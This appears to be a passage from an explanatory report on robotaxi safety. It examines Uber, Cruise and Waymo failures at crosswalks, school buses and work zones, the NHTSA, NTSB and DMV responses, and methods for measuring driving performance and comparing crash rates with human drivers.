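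Vance and Karpathy would expect steady engineering to reduce such failures, and the rise from 1.0% to 69.7% shows that it can when someone has already identified the case. These detection scores don't measure whether the car can detect when it should slow down or ask for help, which is what matters most to Koopman.

Researchers could test whether learning carries over to new kinds of object by removing several dozen kinds, such as tree-hauling trucks, cement mixers and arrow boards, from the training data. They would then train on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the remaining rare kinds, and count after each round how many of the withheld objects the car detected and how many it safely avoided without recognising them. If both counts rose with the number of kinds in training, that would be strong evidence against Marcus. If they stayed flat, each new kind would need its own data, and the number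 of kinds still missing would matter much more.

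## Failures at crosswalks, school buses and work zones in service

Anyone with the dataset can look up the images behind a benchmark error, but when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law, its operator holds most of the evidence and outsiders rely on what regulators publish. In the United States, much of that published evidence comes from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. It can investigate a suspected defect and press the company for a safety recall, a formal remedy by the manufacturer that for robotaxis is usually a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

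Their documents are not equally strong evidence. When NHTSA opens an investigation, it publishes a short notice of what it suspects. In a recall report, the company describes its own defect and has an interest in making it look narrow and already fixed. The NTSB's early accounts draw on video, but the agency can still revise them.

A failure can come from sensing, recognition, the stored map, prediction, the handling of traffic rules, or remote human assistance. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, which the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes as the "virtually undisputed leader" of the robotaxi race. Waymo has therefore probably had the most opportunities to fail, so the number of cases can't show whether its cars are worse than those of Zoox or Tesla.

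### People crossing the road

One night in March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road, away from a crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The NTSB found that the system had detected her nearly six seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

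The sensors had therefore worked, but recognition and prediction failed. The person behind the wheel was supposed to catch such errors but was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. A better crosswalk detector would not have helped, because there was no crosswalk, and the software's designers had in effect assumed that nobody would cross without one. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash.

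In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's robotaxis drove cautiously enough around people in or entering the road, including on crosswalks. Two weeks earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The software failed to recognize what had happened after the impact, which no test of crosswalk or pedestrian detection would have covered.

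On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, although Waymo says the car detected her immediately. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the collision. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign by an elementary school and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

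Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) quotes the company's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

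The comparison seems to begin when the girl appears, but NHTSA is also investigating whether the car used appropriate caution before then, near a school at drop-off time. The notice that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

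Waymo's own figures show how much a slightly lower speed could have mattered. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ slows from speed $v_0$ to speed $v$ according to

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so $2ad$, twice its deceleration times its braking distance, was $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ in miles per hour squared. A car starting at 15 mph needs only $15^2 = 225$ to stop, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. Any starting speed below about 16 mph would have been enough. The figures are rounded, and the girl would have been a little further across the road by then, so this does not establish that a slower car would have missed her. But it shows why fast detection does not fully answer NHTSA's question, which is about the kind of precaution Koopman took when he slowed down for the dog.

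### Cars that stopped for the bus and then drove on

The school-bus investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left, and another arm out at the front to keep children from walking too close to the bumper. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

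According to the news report *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*, Waymo claimed that the bus was partly blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That is plausible for the moment when the car stopped, but less convincing for the rest of the manoeuvre, when it crossed in front of the bus and drove along the side with the sign. Most drivers would also have waited if they saw children stepping off a school bus. Waymo did not immediately answer when the reporter asked whether the car could see the students.

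NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo explained many of them in its recall report of 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

The cars in these cases had correctly stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus. But Waymo also designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The software could determine that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

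The feature for priority vehicles had existed without causing this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions led some cars to wrongly classify themselves as being in the way. The failure therefore began in prediction, which then triggered the wrong one of two traffic rules, while detection of the bus seems to have worked.

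Engineers call this fault a regression, meaning a new version does something worse than the old one. Here, a change to how the cars predict all traffic broke their behaviour in a situation rare in everyday driving. Regressions complicate Karpathy's march of nines, because reliability rises steadily only if each improvement leaves earlier ones intact.

Koopman suspected that end-to-end learning caused the faults, but Waymo describes a conflict between a feature its engineers had designed in and a revised prediction method. Waymo's account covers only the faults before the fix, so Koopman could still be right about some later ones.

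The first known case in Waymo's recall report also dates from 22 September, but it may not be the one in Atlanta. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring, and the car slowed to 5 mph before driving on, whereas NHTSA learned of the Atlanta car from the media. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and began updating the cars on 5 November. They finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November. It reported that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

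### The dispute in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that record vehicles passing the stop arm. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 violations that the district had documented (Topka, 2025). She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

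In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district said the most alarming of the 19 recordings showed a Waymo driving past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district about the problem. Waymo began rolling out new software that day, but some cars did not get it until the 17th, so it was too early for the district's lawyer to conclude on 20 November that the updates were not working. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the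 law.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

The district had recorded 20 incidents by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. Education Week (2026) reports 23 and adds that Atlanta's district had also asked Waymo not to offer rides at those hours. At least one violation, which the NTSB has examined in detail, happened well after the fix had reached every car.

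### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), another preliminary account, describes clear weather, a dry road and daylight. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

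An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the lane beside it. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

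The car's first reaction was correct, and better than the five human drivers'. Its question shows that the software either had low confidence in its reading of the signals or was designed to check them with a person. The worker's one-word answer was wrong, and the car followed it despite the flashing lights and two stop arms. The car met the first of Koopman's four conditions for remote assistance by recognizing when to ask for help, but the worker did not meet the last, which is to answer correctly. The NTSB's account does not explain the worker's mistake. The worker may have had a poor view or too little time, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was inactive.

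The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because Waymo had built it to address a different cause. NHTSA had already asked about this weakness in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which a car or remote worker may decide to pass one. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. With such recordings, investigators could work out where most of these failures arose without relying on the company's summary.

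Waymo could make such mistakes less likely by requiring more evidence to drive on than to stay stopped. For example, it could require two people to agree before a car that has stopped for a school bus moves again. The car would sometimes wait too long behind a bus that was only parked, but that is much less serious than passing a child.

### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's fix for a defect was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It will also examine what caused those later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

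Judging the fix requires knowing how many incidents there were and when they happened. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose author reports having read NHTSA's filing. That most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence that it failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer.

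Waymo's reply makes that interpretation harder to defend. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, the later ones all happened in the roughly 19 weeks between 17 November and the end of March. That period is about twice as long as the first and would have included more than half of the incidents, so the number per week would have dropped by about half at most. Schools were also closed for part of that winter. On the other hand, Waymo may have been driving more miles by then, and publicity may have led more people to report incidents.

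This evidence is consistent with Waymo's claim that its cars have improved, since changes made after November could have ended violations that the recall fix did not. But a lack of citations doesn't prove that the violations have stopped, because someone has to record the car and the police have to act on the recording. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and that number would help to show whether the improvement is real.

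The query may also find several causes. The Oltorf Street violation came from human assistance. Even before the fix, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the faulty predictions, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some of those violations may not have led to citations, but others may have had causes that the fix did not address. If there are several causes, replacing one faulty piece of software is only part of the work, and the rest looks more like Karpathy's patient repair of one failure after another.

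### Closed ramps and rows of cones

Waymo's trouble with work zones followed the same pattern of incident, fix and further incident. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix, Arizona, and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events occurred in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had not recognised the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

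On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered the work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride in May. A Waymo carrying him and his fiancée in the San Francisco area drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade said that there were signs and lights, that the car sped up, and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

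Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. With the second cause, a car could detect every cone and still enter the closed lane because its software ranked another danger higher. Waymo did not break down the seven cases by cause, so it is unclear how far better cone detection would have helped.

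Waymo describes the Phoenix construction zones as planned in advance, so someone could have marked them on the cars' stored maps before the cars set out. A car with that information would not have needed to read the signs. The recall addressed this with a change in operations to identify planned work zones better. The software update improved recognition, gave work zones priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone.

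Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so one confusing layout can cause a cluster of failures within hours. The five events in Phoenix on one day and the seven in the Bay Area on another fit this pattern. Human drivers differ because one person's distraction doesn't make others miss the same closure. But a single correct update fixes the whole fleet, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

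Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had received the update. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a second event the next day. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

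On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones where people and machines were present. The DMV said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

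Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with the 13 recorded entries into work zones in April and May, and three more after the recall.

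The repeated entries fit Koopman's account of a heavy tail but are weaker evidence for Marcus's view. Waymo has not published what the cars detected on 5 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars misread an unfamiliar layout or recognised the closure and responded wrongly.

### Dark signals and deep water

Two other failures happened after cars had recognised the problem. In one, during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars waiting for remote staff blocked intersections. The HeadTopics news summary *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. These figures need better confirmation, because the summary misstates what the remote worker in Austin was asked.

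Remote assistance answered too slowly during the San Francisco power cut and gave a wrong answer in the Oltorf Street violation in Austin. Waymo has since given its cars more freedom to act without remote assistance at dark signals. The same freedom would be dangerous at a school bus, so the company has to decide case by case when to allow it.

The other failure involved flooded roads. In May 2026, Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. The company paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

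### The cases by point of failure

| Case | What the car detected | Where the failure lay | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | The woman, but not what she was | Recognition and prediction, then the safety driver | NTSB |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | A collision, but of the wrong kind | Recognition after the impact | Cruise |
| Waymo, Atlanta bus, September 2025 | Disputed; it stopped at first | Sensing, according to Waymo; possibly also the traffic rule | NHTSA and Waymo |
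| Waymo, school buses, September–November 2025 | The bus | Prediction, which triggered the wrong traffic rule | Waymo |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | The dark signals | Human assistance, too slow | Waymo |
| Waymo, Oltorf Street, January 2026 | A possible active school bus | Human assistance, wrong answer | NTSB, preliminary |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | The child, at once | None established; NHTSA is examining the car's caution | Waymo and NTSB, preliminary |
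| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not the closure signs | Recognition, and possibly the stored map | Waymo |
| Waymo, flooded roads, recall of May 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Choice of response | Waymo |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, or the ranking of hazards | Waymo |
| Waymo, Route 101 work zone, November 2026 | Not published | Unknown | California DMV |
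| Waymo, police traffic break, November 2026 | Not published | Unknown | California DMV |

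## How performance on the road is measured

A benchmark score doesn't show how many real crosswalks, school buses or work zones a car will get wrong in a year. Researchers, companies and regulators use several methods to estimate that number more closely, from tests on unfamiliar recordings to comparisons of a fleet's crashes with those of human drivers.

### From frames to encounters

Most detection benchmarks score single frames, but a pedestrian's safety depends on the whole encounter, meaning one car's approach to one crosswalk. Suppose a detector misses the crosswalk in 5% of frames, and the camera records 30 frames during the second or so in which the car has to notice it. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the crosswalk in all 30 frames is

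$$0.05^{30} \approx 9 \times 10^{-40}$$

so it would practically never happen. If the errors are fully correlated, a detector that misses a crosswalk in one frame misses it in all of them, and the car fails to detect 5% of crosswalks. Both detectors get the same frame-by-frame score.

Real errors fall in between. Glare may spoil only a few frames, but worn paint looks much the same from frame to frame. The result depends on how many independent observations the 30 frames effectively provide.

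| Independent looks | Crosswalks missed in every frame |
|---|---|
| 30 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

Researchers have to group frames into encounters to find out which row applies. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) does this for people crossing the road. It tracks pedestrians through a video, converts their movements into a barcode-like pattern, and looks for the closest match among 104 simulated crossings. On real recordings, it could identify crossings even when groups of people merged or split up. It sorts encounters by type but doesn't score how a car handles them.

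Encounter counts also show how much testing a claim of reliability needs. If a car fails at a rate $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails fewer than one time in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the car fails once, the company needs about 474,000 encounters in total.

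The encounters also have to be independent and involve the same software. Driving past the same 500 crosswalks 600 times each is much weaker evidence than driving past 300,000 different crosswalks. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive on past stopped school buses, so the encounters that earlier versions had handled correctly were poor evidence about the new one. A fleet with 3,000 school-bus encounters a week would need almost two years to collect 300,000, and its software would probably change many times in that time. Tests that produce rare encounters on demand are therefore hard to avoid.

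### Testing on someone else's recordings

A geographically disjoint split changes the streets but keeps the cameras and labelling rules, while testing on a different dataset changes all three. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) did the latter in *Pedestrian Detection*, using two collections of street images, Caltech and CityPersons. Caltech comes from about ten hours of driving in Los Angeles and contains 1,273 different people, while CityPersons covers cities in and around Germany and contains 19,238.

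The table gives miss rates in percent, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, so lower is better. BGCNet is a specialised pedestrian detector, while Cascade R-CNN is a general object detector.

| Training data → test data | BGCNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech → Caltech | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CityPersons → Caltech | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| CityPersons → CityPersons | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Caltech → CityPersons | 41.4 | 36.5 |

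The specialised detector performs better than the other detector when training and test images come from the same dataset, and worse when they don't. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to design choices that suit one dataset too closely. The small variety of people in Caltech adds to the problem, since both detectors do very badly on CityPersons after training on Caltech.

More varied training data closed much of the gap. The team trained Cascade R-CNN on a large collection of street and surveillance images, then on recordings from 31 European cities. Its miss rate on Caltech fell to 2.5, lower than after training on Caltech itself. This fits the mapping results on Argoverse 2, where a wider variety of places also helped. But all these figures are for people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. When a large part of the person was hidden, the same detector's miss rate was 31.0.

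Models that predict whether someone is about to cross transfer less well to new datasets. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti et al., 2022) tested eleven models on two datasets, PIE and JAAD. Every model did worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and some did worse than random guessing based on how often people cross.

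They also measured calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. On one test set, two models distinguished people who would cross from people who wouldn't about equally well, but one model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, and the other's by nine. Koopman's first condition for remote assistance is that a car asks for help when it needs it, which is harder with a badly calibrated model.

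Both studies predate current models, so their exact scores are out of date. Researchers have also made the tests more demanding since 2022. Disjoint splits have become common in online mapping, and some newer benchmarks score the path a car plans instead of the objects it detects. These changes don't show that the transfer problem has gone away, though. Training a model on one dataset and testing it on another still can't separate the effect of new streets from that of new cameras or labelling rules.

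### Errors that change the path

Average precision doesn't account for the consequences of an error. One remedy is to run a planner twice, first with the true positions of everything in the scene and then with the detector's output, and measure how far apart the two planned paths are. An error that turns a stop into a collision then counts much more than one that barely changes the path. However, the score depends on the planner. If the planner doesn't take crosswalks into account, missing every crosswalk won't lower a detector's score.

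In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of paths for a different purpose. They used an image-editing model to insert hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface, into real nuScenes images while changing as little else as possible. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited images, covering 21 kinds of hazard or conflict.

The human driver's recorded path can't serve as the right answer, because it may go straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark out a region that the car should avoid. A planned path scores zero if it enters the region. Otherwise its score is

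$$\min\left(\frac{d}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right)$$

where $d$ is the smallest gap between the car and the region, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the gap that the task requires.

Seven planners entered the region in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. They did react to the hazards. Adding one moved the planned path by 1.25 to 2.20 m on average, mostly forwards or backwards, but the change was usually too small or in the wrong place. ST-P3, a planner from 2022, had the best clearance score, 21.0 out of 100, and a planner from 2026 had the worst, 4.9.

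These percentages are not crash rates, because the planners work from a recorded moment, whereas a real car would keep replanning as it approached and might react once the hazard was closer. The hazards may also look slightly artificial, although people who checked a sample of 168 edited scenes approved 163. The test can't show whether a planner failed to detect a hazard or detected it and chose a bad path.

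### Tests that let mistakes build up

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next, so a small early error can grow into a serious one. *Dash2Sim*, by Ghosh and colleagues, builds such tests from ordinary dashcam videos of work zones. The software matches each video to Google Street View images with known locations to find the scale of the scene and the car's route. It then places vehicles, cones and barriers in three dimensions and adds a road map from OpenStreetMap.

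The team checks each reconstruction by replaying the original human drive in the simulator. The driver had no incidents, so a low score on the replay probably means the reconstruction or the map is wrong. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed with scores above 90 out of 100. This filter needs no manual labels, but it may discard unusual scenes that were reconstructed correctly.

The best planner, which combines a learned planner with rule-based safety checks, scored 59.7 in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. A planner made entirely of hand-written rules scored 53.7, and three purely learned ones scored between 18.0 and 40.3. The planners often did not make the lane changes that the temporary layout required. Marcus would expect rules to cope better than learned behaviour with unfamiliar layouts, and here they did, though still badly. The test gives the planners the positions of objects, so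 it measures their decisions but not their vision.

An outside tester can also examine a complete driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. That result can't be applied to commercial robotaxis, which run different software. A crash rate from any such test is also only as realistic as the mix of situations tested.

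### Watching cars in traffic

A carmaker can install new software in customers' cars and let it plan without controlling the car, a practice Tesla calls shadow mode. The car records moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. This can find rare events quickly. If a million cars each drive 30 miles a day, something that happens once in 10 million miles will turn up about three times a day.

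But the driver may be wrong, and since the software never controls the car, nobody learns what would have happened if it had. Outsiders also depend on the company to publish its findings.

Companies that test with a safety driver can count disengagements, which are times when the automated system gives up control or the driver takes over. California requires them to report these. The count depends heavily on the route and the driver's caution, so a company can improve its figures by choosing easier roads. A robotaxi without a driver has nobody on board to take over, so the nearest equivalent is the number of requests for remote assistance, which companies don't publish.

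Takeovers can also distort crash statistics. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts a crash against the automated system even if the safety driver took over at the last moment to try to avoid it. Otherwise some of the system's worst failures would be recorded as human driving.

Outside observers can record mistakes that cause no crash and that the company may not report. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded such mistakes, but they miss any that happen near buses without cameras.

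Comparing two independent records of violations gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations, the company's own monitoring finds 30, and 15 appear in both. The cameras then caught half of the company's 30. If they also caught half of all violations, the total is about 40, including five that neither record contains. In practice, some violations are hard for both to detect, so the true total would probably be higher.

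### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The largest body of evidence on robotaxi safety compares crashes per mile. It mainly covers Waymo because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which no federal rule requires US companies to report. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

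According to newer figures on Waymo's website, its cars drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had six crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 81 expected for human drivers. A later edition of Waymo's figures gives the same percentage. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's September claim about serious crashes of all kinds. All these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

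Waymo bases its human baseline on police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police.

That last correction has little effect on the estimated reduction in pedestrian crashes. Without it, the expected number of crashes would fall from 81 to about 55, and the six that occurred would still be 89% fewer than expected. With only six crashes, chance also affects the estimate. If the baseline of 81 is right, a standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%.

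Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check in a July 2026 preprint. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring costly sensor damage and the company name on the car. They considered 22% reportable or possibly reportable. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. This supports Waymo's general claim, but the 68% figure covers all types of crash and doesn't directly confirm the result for pedestrians.

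The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes there, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes, different periods and different human baselines. Waymo's baseline for human drivers in San Francisco is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles. Jacobs' *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the IIHS baseline as only 4.06 for all reportable crashes in the study's four cities combined.

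Waymo's weighting probably accounts for some of this. The IIHS baseline from Teoh and colleagues covers whole urban areas, where many miles are driven on quieter streets than the ones robotaxis serve. If Waymo's cars do drive mostly in busy districts, that baseline is too low and understates their advantage, though Waymo's own percentages overstate it if the weighting goes too far.

### What critics question

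Jacobs points out that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against a sober, attentive driver. That is a fair objection to calling the cars better than a good driver, but the average is still a sensible baseline for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because it reflects the drivers already on its streets.

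Newer human-driven cars have features such as automatic braking, so they might also be a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all human-driven vehicles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with only the latest human-driven vehicles, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

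Robotaxis often travel empty, which makes their crashes look less harmful. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that no passenger was on board in 52.1% of driverless crashes. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of serious crashes that injure someone. Empty seats lower Waymo's total for all injuries but not its figures for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

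The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify them and compared its answers with separate data on where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced the model. The IIHS researchers read such descriptions themselves, and at least two of three agreed on most cases, so the framing may have influenced them less. They still had only the company's account of many details.

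Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles for a firm comparison with human drivers on deaths. At the national average of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about two in 220.6 million miles. The safety figures also apply only to the kinds of road in the data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

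### Fewer crashes, same mistake

A fleet can crash much less than human drivers and still repeat one rare error, because a crash rate combines everything that happens on the road. Waymo's largest gains come from common situations. At intersections, for example, its cars had 13 injury-causing crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 340. Mistakes around school buses are rare and seldom hurt anyone, so they hardly affect the overall rate.

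As an invented example, suppose Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 1,000 times over those 220.6 million miles, and one pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would add one crash to the six that injured pedestrians, and the reduction would fall from 93% to 91%. A parent would reasonably consider 1,000 violations a serious problem, but they would barely change the statistic.

Shared software makes this pattern more likely, because every car can repeat the same fault and still monitor the road steadily enough to prevent ordinary crashes. The comparison excludes freeways, so Waymo's entries into freeway work zones would not have changed the result even if someone had been hurt.

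The mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. Jang compared each crash type's share of the total, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company. Among driverless crashes, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Waymo's own breakdown also shows uneven gains, with injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind falling by only 48%. A low overall crash rate therefore doesn't guarantee an equally low rate for every kind of error.

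### Violations without a denominator

A rate is a count of events divided by the number of opportunities for them, such as miles driven, and both numbers must cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but notes that the incidents came from several places while the miles were driven only in California. The incidents also include near misses and software faults that nobody would report to the police, so the rate can't be fairly compared with the similar figure for human crashes, about 2.1 per million miles.

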